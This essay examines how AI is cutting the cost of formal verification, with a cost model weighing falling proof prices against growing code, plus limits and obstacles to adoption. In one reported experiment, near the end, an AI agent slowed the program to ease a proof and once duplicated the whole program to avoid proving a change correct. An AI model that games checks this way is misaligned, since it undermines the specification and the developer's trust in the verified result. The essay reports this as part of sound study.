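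Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving, but sees little evidence that it will help as much with models and specifications, where most of the difficulty lies.

One reader replied that Dickson attacks a more ambitious goal than the proposals require. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require an impossible simulation, but proving that a synthesis machine cannot make certain listed pathogens would not. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who wrote a related proposal with the physicist Max Tegmark, suggests a machine that makes only sequences with a digital signature from an approved authority. That requirement can be stated precisely, much like the requirement that Signal's messages stay secret. Whoever signs the sequences must still make the biological judgement, and the proof must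 assume that nobody can tamper with the hardware.

Omohundro's near-term aim is to protect software and hardware from AI attacks, not to detect bad thoughts inside a transformer. An untrusted AI could design these systems and supply machine-checked proofs about them, so nothing would need to be proved about the AI's own weights.

Another commenter accepts that people can prove a program does what they want, but doubts that they can prove it harms nothing else. For example, a program might send an ordinary series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe all the other systems the program might reach and what counts as damage to them.

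Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* suggests avoiding the weights altogether. A powerful network would learn an algorithm, then write it as ordinary, verified code. This would work for the four-number transformer. A few lines of Lean, like the function `larger`, can find the maximum every time, and proving them correct is much easier than any of the 102 strategies. But the method works here because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. Tegmark conjectures that smarter networks will be able to turn more of what they have learned into code, though it isn't clear how much of a skill like recognising a cat could be written this way. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic welcomes AI-written verified software but argues that it can't replace safety work on general AI systems, partly because a developer who gave up such systems would not be competitive.

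### A proof nobody has found and a property nobody can state

Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026. The Fermat and Signal proofs show that the forecast was good, and possibly cautious. They also support Dickson's view that AI would help with proving. Dickson was probably too pessimistic about specifying software, since agents drafted much of Signal's specifications under human guidance. No comparable specifications exist for the effects of a virus or a conversation.

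For the aircraft collision network, the properties already exist and the difficulty is proving them in a reasonable time. Better provers could help in a way that few people seem to have tried. The theorem behind a compact proof is about an ordinary program that calculates a bound on a network's accuracy, so a language-model prover could invent new programs of this kind and prove in Lean that they never overstate the accuracy. A trick that exposes more cancellation would help with every network of the same design, though noise in the weights would still limit how short some proofs could get.

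The sentence classifier in the competition has a different problem. Part of its benchmark is about recognising when someone asks a chatbot if it is a robot. To state this mathematically, the benchmark's designers turned each question and several rephrasings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space, then drew the smallest box that contains them. The theorem is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But the box also contains points that match no sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this mismatch between the numbers and what they represent the "embedding gap". A faster verifier could prove the theorem for more boxes, but it couldn't show whether the boxes cover all the ways people ask the question.

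## Whether proof cost falls as fast as systems grow

There are now enough machine-checked proofs of ordinary programs and theorems to compare their costs. In the table below, a dash means no figure is public, and "est." marks a rough estimate. Every proof listed also relies on its proof checker being correct.

| Object and property | Size | Size of proof | Human time | Money or tokens | Trusted base |
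|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: code meets its specification | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20.5 person-years | $3.1 million, with design and coding | 4,900-line specification; in 2009 also compiler, hardware, assembly code |
| 672 Putnam problems (Forall) | 672 statements | – | – | $3,169 | Statements |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines of Lean | – (11 days elapsed) | 6 billion output tokens, est. $300,000–880,000 | One-line statement |
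| Navier–Stokes | 166 pages | – | – (17 hours elapsed) | – | Statement and definitions |
| SymCrypt: correct results, no panics | 16,680 lines of Rust | 125,000 lines of Lean | – | est. $50,000 | 2,827-line specification, Aeneas, compiler |
| liblzma's main decoder: memory safety, agreement with a model | 338 lines of C | 183,268 lines of Rocq | – (70 days elapsed) | – | Models of C and the decoder, compiler |
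| Signal: protocol security | 140,000 instructions | 6.5 million lines of Lean | est. 20 person-weeks | – | 26,000 lines, cryptographic functions |
| 123 libraries: no crashes | 239 entry points | 180 million lines of Rocq | – | – | Processor and Linux models, test functions |
| secunet's ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and SSH: no run-time errors | – | – | 16 hours | €150 | SPARK tools, solvers, compiler |
| Four-number transformer: at least 95.3% accuracy | 8,320 weights | 34 million operations | – | – | Description of the network |

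Most of these rows are hard to compare. The proofs of theorems have no program to measure them against, and the transformer's proof consists of arithmetic operations instead of lines. Elapsed time is a poor measure of labour, and the AI prices exclude people's time, which seL4's $3.1 million includes. Signal and the 123 libraries are the most comparable, because both sets of proofs are about machine instructions.

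### A growth condition

The symmetric scaling hypothesis compares two rates. A simple model makes the comparison exact, though nobody has tested it against data.

Suppose the effort of a proof grows as the size of the program to the power a. If a = 1, a program twice as large takes twice the effort, and if a = 2, it takes four times the effort. Suppose also that the cost of a unit of effort halves every h months and that the program's size doubles every d months. After t months, the total cost has changed by a factor of

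(2^(t/d))^a × 2^(−t/h) = 2^(t(a/d − 1/h))

The cost stays flat if d = a × h, and it rises if size doubles any faster.

Theorem estimates that performance doubles every two months. If performance means proofs per dollar, the cost of a given proof halves every two months (h = 2). Programs could then double in size every two months at the same proof cost if cost is proportional to size (a = 1), but only every four months if cost grows with the square of size (a = 2). The next table shows how much programs could grow in a year without raising the cost of proof.

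| Cost halves every | Growth allowed if a = 1 | Growth allowed if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 3.2 months | 13-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |

The same model can be used to estimate how long closing an existing gap would take. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. If a = 1, the cost per unit of effort would have to halve 12 times before verifying Linux cost what verifying seL4 costs now. That would take two years with h = 2 and 12 years with h = 12. If a = 2, it would take four years and 24 years, respectively. All four estimates assume that Linux stops growing.

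### How steeply effort rises with size

The case for a = 2 comes mainly from seL4. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting software from AI-assisted attacks, starts from the quadratic relationship between specification size and proof effort. It adds that the specifications of seL4's components grow roughly in proportion to their code.

The essay then asks how large a program people could verify with 7,500 person-years, an estimate from 2008 of the work that had gone into Linux. It takes seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. If AI speeds up the work s-fold, the largest feasible program has

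10,000 × (7,500 × s / 20)^(1/a) lines

The essay considers only a = 2, but the formula also works for a = 1.

| AI speed-up | Largest program if a = 2 | Largest program if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 lines | 3.8 million lines |
| 10-fold | 610,000 lines | 38 million lines |
| 100-fold | 1.9 million lines | 380 million lines |

If a = 1, a tenfold speed-up is almost enough for Linux. If a = 2, even a hundredfold speed-up is far from enough for Linux or for Chrome, which has about 50 million lines. The essay gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years. That range already looks too low for some work, such as SymCrypt, where verification time fell from months to about a week.

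Recent proofs suggest that a may be closer to 1. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions in the 123-library project. Signal's program has 7.8 times as many instructions and 10.8 times as many lines of proof, so 7.8^a = 10.8 and a ≈ 1.16. This is weak evidence because it rests on two proofs that use different proof assistants and processors, but Signal's specification is also far more demanding, which should have raised the estimate. In SymCrypt, ML-DSA has 2.5 times as much code as FrodoKEM and a slightly lower proof-to-code ratio. If a were 2, ML-DSA's ratio should be about 2.5 times FrodoKEM's.

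The exponent also depends on how engineers design a program. If a = 2, verifying 100,000 lines as a single piece would take 100 times as much effort as seL4, or 2,000 person-years. Ten independent parts of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years, plus the work of specifying how they interact. Effort then grows in proportion to the number of parts, if they stay the same size. seL4 was hard to divide this way because its parts depend heavily on one another. Many large programs have parts that depend less on one another, but developers seldom write down exactly what each part may assume about the others.

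### Falling AI prices

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This corresponds to

h = 12 / log₂(13) ≈ 3.2 months

Prices on PutnamBench have fallen faster. Aleph cost $68 per problem in January and Forall cost $4.72 in October, a 14-fold drop in nine months, or a halving every 2.3 months. The price of program proofs may not have fallen as quickly.

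One model release can account for a whole halving. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than Opus 5 on 36 tasks in the 123-library project. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that its tokens also cost 20% less. Together these bring the cost of a proof to

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

or slightly less than half. Anthropic puts the saving on typical workloads at about 40%, so proofs seem to have benefited more than most tasks. The price of rereading stored input fell even further, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. Agents that reread a long proof after every edit should benefit most from this.

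These figures may be too optimistic for the hardest proofs. After one model solves a task, cheaper models can often solve it too, so its price falls quickly. But a team attempting a larger program may always need the newest and most expensive model. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* points out that nobody yet knows which verification tasks models get better at as they get bigger. The cost of some parts of the work could therefore take much longer to halve than the cost of others.

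### How fast code is growing

Measurements of how fast systems grow are much harder to find than measurements of proof cost. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that verification has not kept pace. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, says the gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to check it is widening. Neither gives a growth rate.

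Ammann's claim describes a jump in output rather than steady growth. If the world suddenly wrote 100 times as many programs of the same size, the cost of proof would have to halve 6.6 times to compensate, which would take about 13 months with h = 2 and 21 months with h = 3.2. The value of a doesn't matter here because the programs are no larger. If each program became 100 times as large instead, the wait would be twice as long with a = 2.

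The same models write the code and the proofs, so a fall in token prices makes both cheaper. Suppose developers keep spending the same amount on code while its price halves every h months. The amount of code they produce then doubles every h months, which is exactly the limit for a = 1. The total cost of proof stays flat if they write more programs of the same size. It rises if they write larger programs and a is above 1, or if they spend more on code each year. Proof costs can fall faster than the amount of code grows only if the price of proof falls faster than the price of code, or if demand for code levels off.

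Proofs currently cost much more than code. The 100,000-line compiler that de Moura describes cost less than $0.20 per line to write, while SymCrypt's proofs cost a few dollars per line. Spiwack (2026) guesses in *Are we formal proofs yet?* that an AI agent's proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the program. A developer who wanted to prove everything would therefore spend most of their AI budget on proofs, even if that budget never grew.

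Theorem's *lf-lean* charts the software that AI can write and prove correct against the software that AI can write when people have to review it. It measures both by how long the program would take a person to write. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on proof length, which is a poor guide to how much the software does. However, the chart has only a handful of benchmarks for verified software, and they don't include the large proofs of late 2026.

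Programs also change faster than they used to. In *The Final Form of Software Development*, by the security company zkSecurity, one developer describes merging 200 to 600 AI-written changes a day from a phone, with Lean checking the proofs. If each check took three hours, as some of the library proofs do, 400 changes a day would need 50 machines running 24 hours a day. At $4 an hour each, the machines would cost $4,800 a day, not including the cost of using agents to repair proofs.

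Suppose each repair costs a fixed share of what the original proof cost. If program size and the number of changes both double every year, yearly repair costs grow 4-fold with a = 1 and 8-fold with a = 2. To keep them flat, the cost of a unit of effort would have to halve every six months with a = 1 or every four months with a = 2. Epoch AI's estimate is faster than both rates, so AI prices could fall fast enough even in this case.

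### When human review does not get cheaper

The growth condition treats all the effort as work for an AI. Suppose instead that human review makes up a share r of the original cost and never gets cheaper, while the rest becomes s times cheaper. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

r + (1 − r)/s

If 10% of the original verification cost is unaffected by cheaper proofs (r = 10%), making proofs 100 times cheaper cuts the total to about 11% of what it was. Even free proofs would only cut it to 10%, a tenfold saving. If the cost of proofs halves every two months (h = 2), they would be 64 times cheaper after a year, and most of the possible saving would already have been made.

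For some projects, the limit on savings from cheaper proofs is much lower. Verifying a new SymCrypt algorithm costs an estimated $5,500 in model usage and $2,400 in review, so free proofs would cut the total by a factor of 3.3. The secunet components needed about $1,200 of supervision and €150 of AI usage, so free proofs would save little more than a tenth. For Signal, the limit is between 4-fold and 50-fold, depending on what the computing cost.

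Review's share of the cost also rises if there is more to review each year. Suppose review starts at r = 10% of the project's cost and the specification doubles in size every year. After a little over three years, review alone costs as much as the entire project did at the start, even if the proofs are free.

There are two ways to avoid this. The specification can grow more slowly than the program, as it does when the goal is only to prove that the program never crashes. Or AI can make review faster, for example by finding disagreements between independently written specifications.

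In *Lean Squad* (2026), Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, describes AI agents that study a project's code, write specifications and prove theorems about the code in Lean, with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Lean Squad runs as an automated workflow on GitHub, so a project could use it to update proofs as its code changes.

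A bug in an autopilot is worth finding even if nobody has read the specification that exposed it. The 1,200 theorems are harder to value, because their specifications may have gaps and they presumably describe a Lean translation of the code rather than the code itself. Tolmach and Klaus give a similar example, in which the head of Claude Code at Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit and got 16 fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not proof that the code is correct. They add that a formal model can be useful before anyone proves anything, because developers can test the real program against it.

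### Very long proofs and provable designs

Some programs will remain infeasible to verify, however cheap AI becomes. Turing's work rules out a method that decides correctness for every program, and even a very short program can need an enormous proof. The Python function below searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

```
def search():
    m = 3
    while True:
        for n in range(3, m + 1):
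            for a in range(1, m + 1):
                for b in range(1, m + 1):
                    for c in range(1, m + 1):
                        assert a**n + b**n != c**n
        m += 1
```

On a computer with unlimited memory, this function would eventually try every combination and crash if it found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving that these nine lines never crash therefore requires proving the theorem, which took Claude 13 million lines of Lean.

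No general method can calculate how long such proofs get. If you could calculate an upper limit on the length of any provable statement's shortest proof, you could find out whether a program ever stops by checking every possible proof of "this program stops" up to that limit. If a program stops, a step-by-step record of its run is a proof that it does, so a search that found no proof would show that the program runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The shortest proofs must therefore sometimes be longer than any calculable limit, and no single value of a can hold for all programs.

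The US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends an argument by Kurt Gödel to AI systems. NIST presents the proof as a reason to monitor and update these systems continuously. Such arguments count against there being one method that could guarantee the safety of every AI, but people can still verify particular programs.

Engineers also choose which programs to write. If the function above printed a counterexample instead of crashing, it would do the same job, and proving that it never crashes would be easy because the proof would no longer depend on Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean code below applies the same idea to compression. It compresses some data, decompresses the result, and keeps the compressed version only if the decompressed data matches the original.

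```
abbrev Bytes := List UInt8

def store (comp : Bytes → Bytes) (decomp : Bytes → Option Bytes)
    (d : Bytes) : Bool × Bytes :=
  if decomp (comp d) = some d then (true, comp d) else (false, d)

def restore (decomp : Bytes → Option Bytes)
    (s : Bool × Bytes) : Option Bytes :=
  if s.1 then decomp s.2 else some s.2

theorem round_trip (comp : Bytes → Bytes)
    (decomp : Bytes → Option Bytes) (d : Bytes) :
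    restore decomp (store comp decomp d) = some d := by
  by_cases h : decomp (comp d) = some d <;> simp [store, restore, h]
```

The value `true` or `false` records whether the data is compressed. The one-line proof works for any `comp` and `decomp`, so its length doesn't depend on the size of the compressor, and a = 0 for this property. The short proof requires the program to decompress everything once more. Somebody must also prove that the compressor and decompressor never crash or run forever, since the theorem assumes that they always return an answer.

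This works only when a program can easily check its own result. An app can't run a test to find out whether an attacker has read a message, so Signal needed a long proof. Another approach is to generate the program and its proof together. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a way to extend seL4's methods to larger systems. This approach helps most with new software, because an existing program like Linux was not designed to make proofs short.

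### Optimists, sceptics and adoption

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would fully automate proof writing within a few years, and that people would then stop looking at AI-written code, much as they already ignore compiler-generated machine code. By November 2026 Keles thought AI had made formal verification mainstream, but expected engineers to build around particular verified components instead of proving everything. Lean had more than 250,000 installations by June, according to Lean, so interest has spread beyond a few specialists.

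De Moura's hopes depend more on reuse. In an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura discusses a verified software stack, in which verified programs rest on other verified programs. If it worked as intended, the developer of a new program would have to prove only the new part. This would keep a close to 1, provided that the parts have precise specifications and their proofs can be combined. Galois warns that verified systems are still mostly isolated from one another.

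Tegmark and Omohundro made the most ambitious case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that advanced AI would soon make it possible to build even very powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements. Tegmark (2026) presents a much narrower project to verify Signal's Rust code in Lean. This includes checking whether a function that splits a large number into five pieces calculates the right remainder. Progress on that kind of code is weak evidence that similar proofs are possible for trained networks or their effects on the world.

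Others argue that proof is becoming more valuable. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, Jason Gross of Theorem says that AI is making attacks much cheaper, and that only verification can provide a defence that outlasts several generations of models. Gross's company sells verification, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If attackers can search a program for bugs at almost no cost, any remaining bug becomes much more dangerous, while a proof that the program has no bugs of a certain kind keeps its value.

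Two experiments by specialists came to nearly opposite conclusions about productivity. In one, described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person used a group of AI agents to build a verified stack and measured what it cost. The paper concludes that machine checking is worth its cost when AI produces work so quickly, because nobody could otherwise rely on so much of it. Its author does not claim that the result applies to other people.

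Spiwack, who has a PhD in formal proofs, gave an agent the smaller task of writing a SAT solver and proving it correct. A SAT solver determines whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Spiwack wrote the specifications and almost nothing else. This was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing the program without a proof. Spiwack at first left out parts of the main invariant, which was about 50 lines long, and the agent spent a long time on proofs that could not succeed.

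Spiwack also had to keep reading the code, contrary to Kleppmann's prediction, because the specification set no speed requirement and the agent sometimes made the program slower to simplify a proof. Once, the agent duplicated the whole program to avoid proving a change correct. The weekly token allowance usually lasted less than two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results. However, the agent was good at adding missing lemmas in other files and repairing proofs after a change.

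These results are compatible. Proof slows down an expert who could have written a small program alone, but it may save time for someone directing more AI-written code than a person can read. The SAT solver is a single small trial, and its author suggests less extreme ways of combining agents and proofs. For now, the economic case for proof seems strongest where bugs are expensive or where no one would read the code.

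ARIA is paying teams to test the case on production software. One team, at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, is working on Keystone, which *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes as verified software for running language models and answering users' queries. A bug in such software could let one customer see another's data when both share a processor. The project would also provide a figure for the cost of verifying a kind of software that has changed quickly and has no long-established standard.

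People may not use a verified program even if its proof is free. The essay on cyber resilience cites miTLS, which took ten years to develop and is a verified program for encrypted internet connections. Most developers stayed with OpenSSL, partly because switching would have meant rewriting their applications. When Firefox adopted a verified cryptographic library, its unfamiliar coding style caused difficulties. Shull (2026) lists similar obstacles in US defence software, where verification needs specialists, unusual tools and close coordination with the developers.

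Proofs of free libraries are also hard to fund, because the maintainers bear the cost while every user benefits, so each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Cheaper proofs make this easier to solve, because each user's share can be as small as the $14 estimated for OpenSSL. AI could also adapt a verified library to the interface of the one it replaces, which might have helped miTLS. AI can do less for a water company or hospital that is reluctant to install even urgent security updates.
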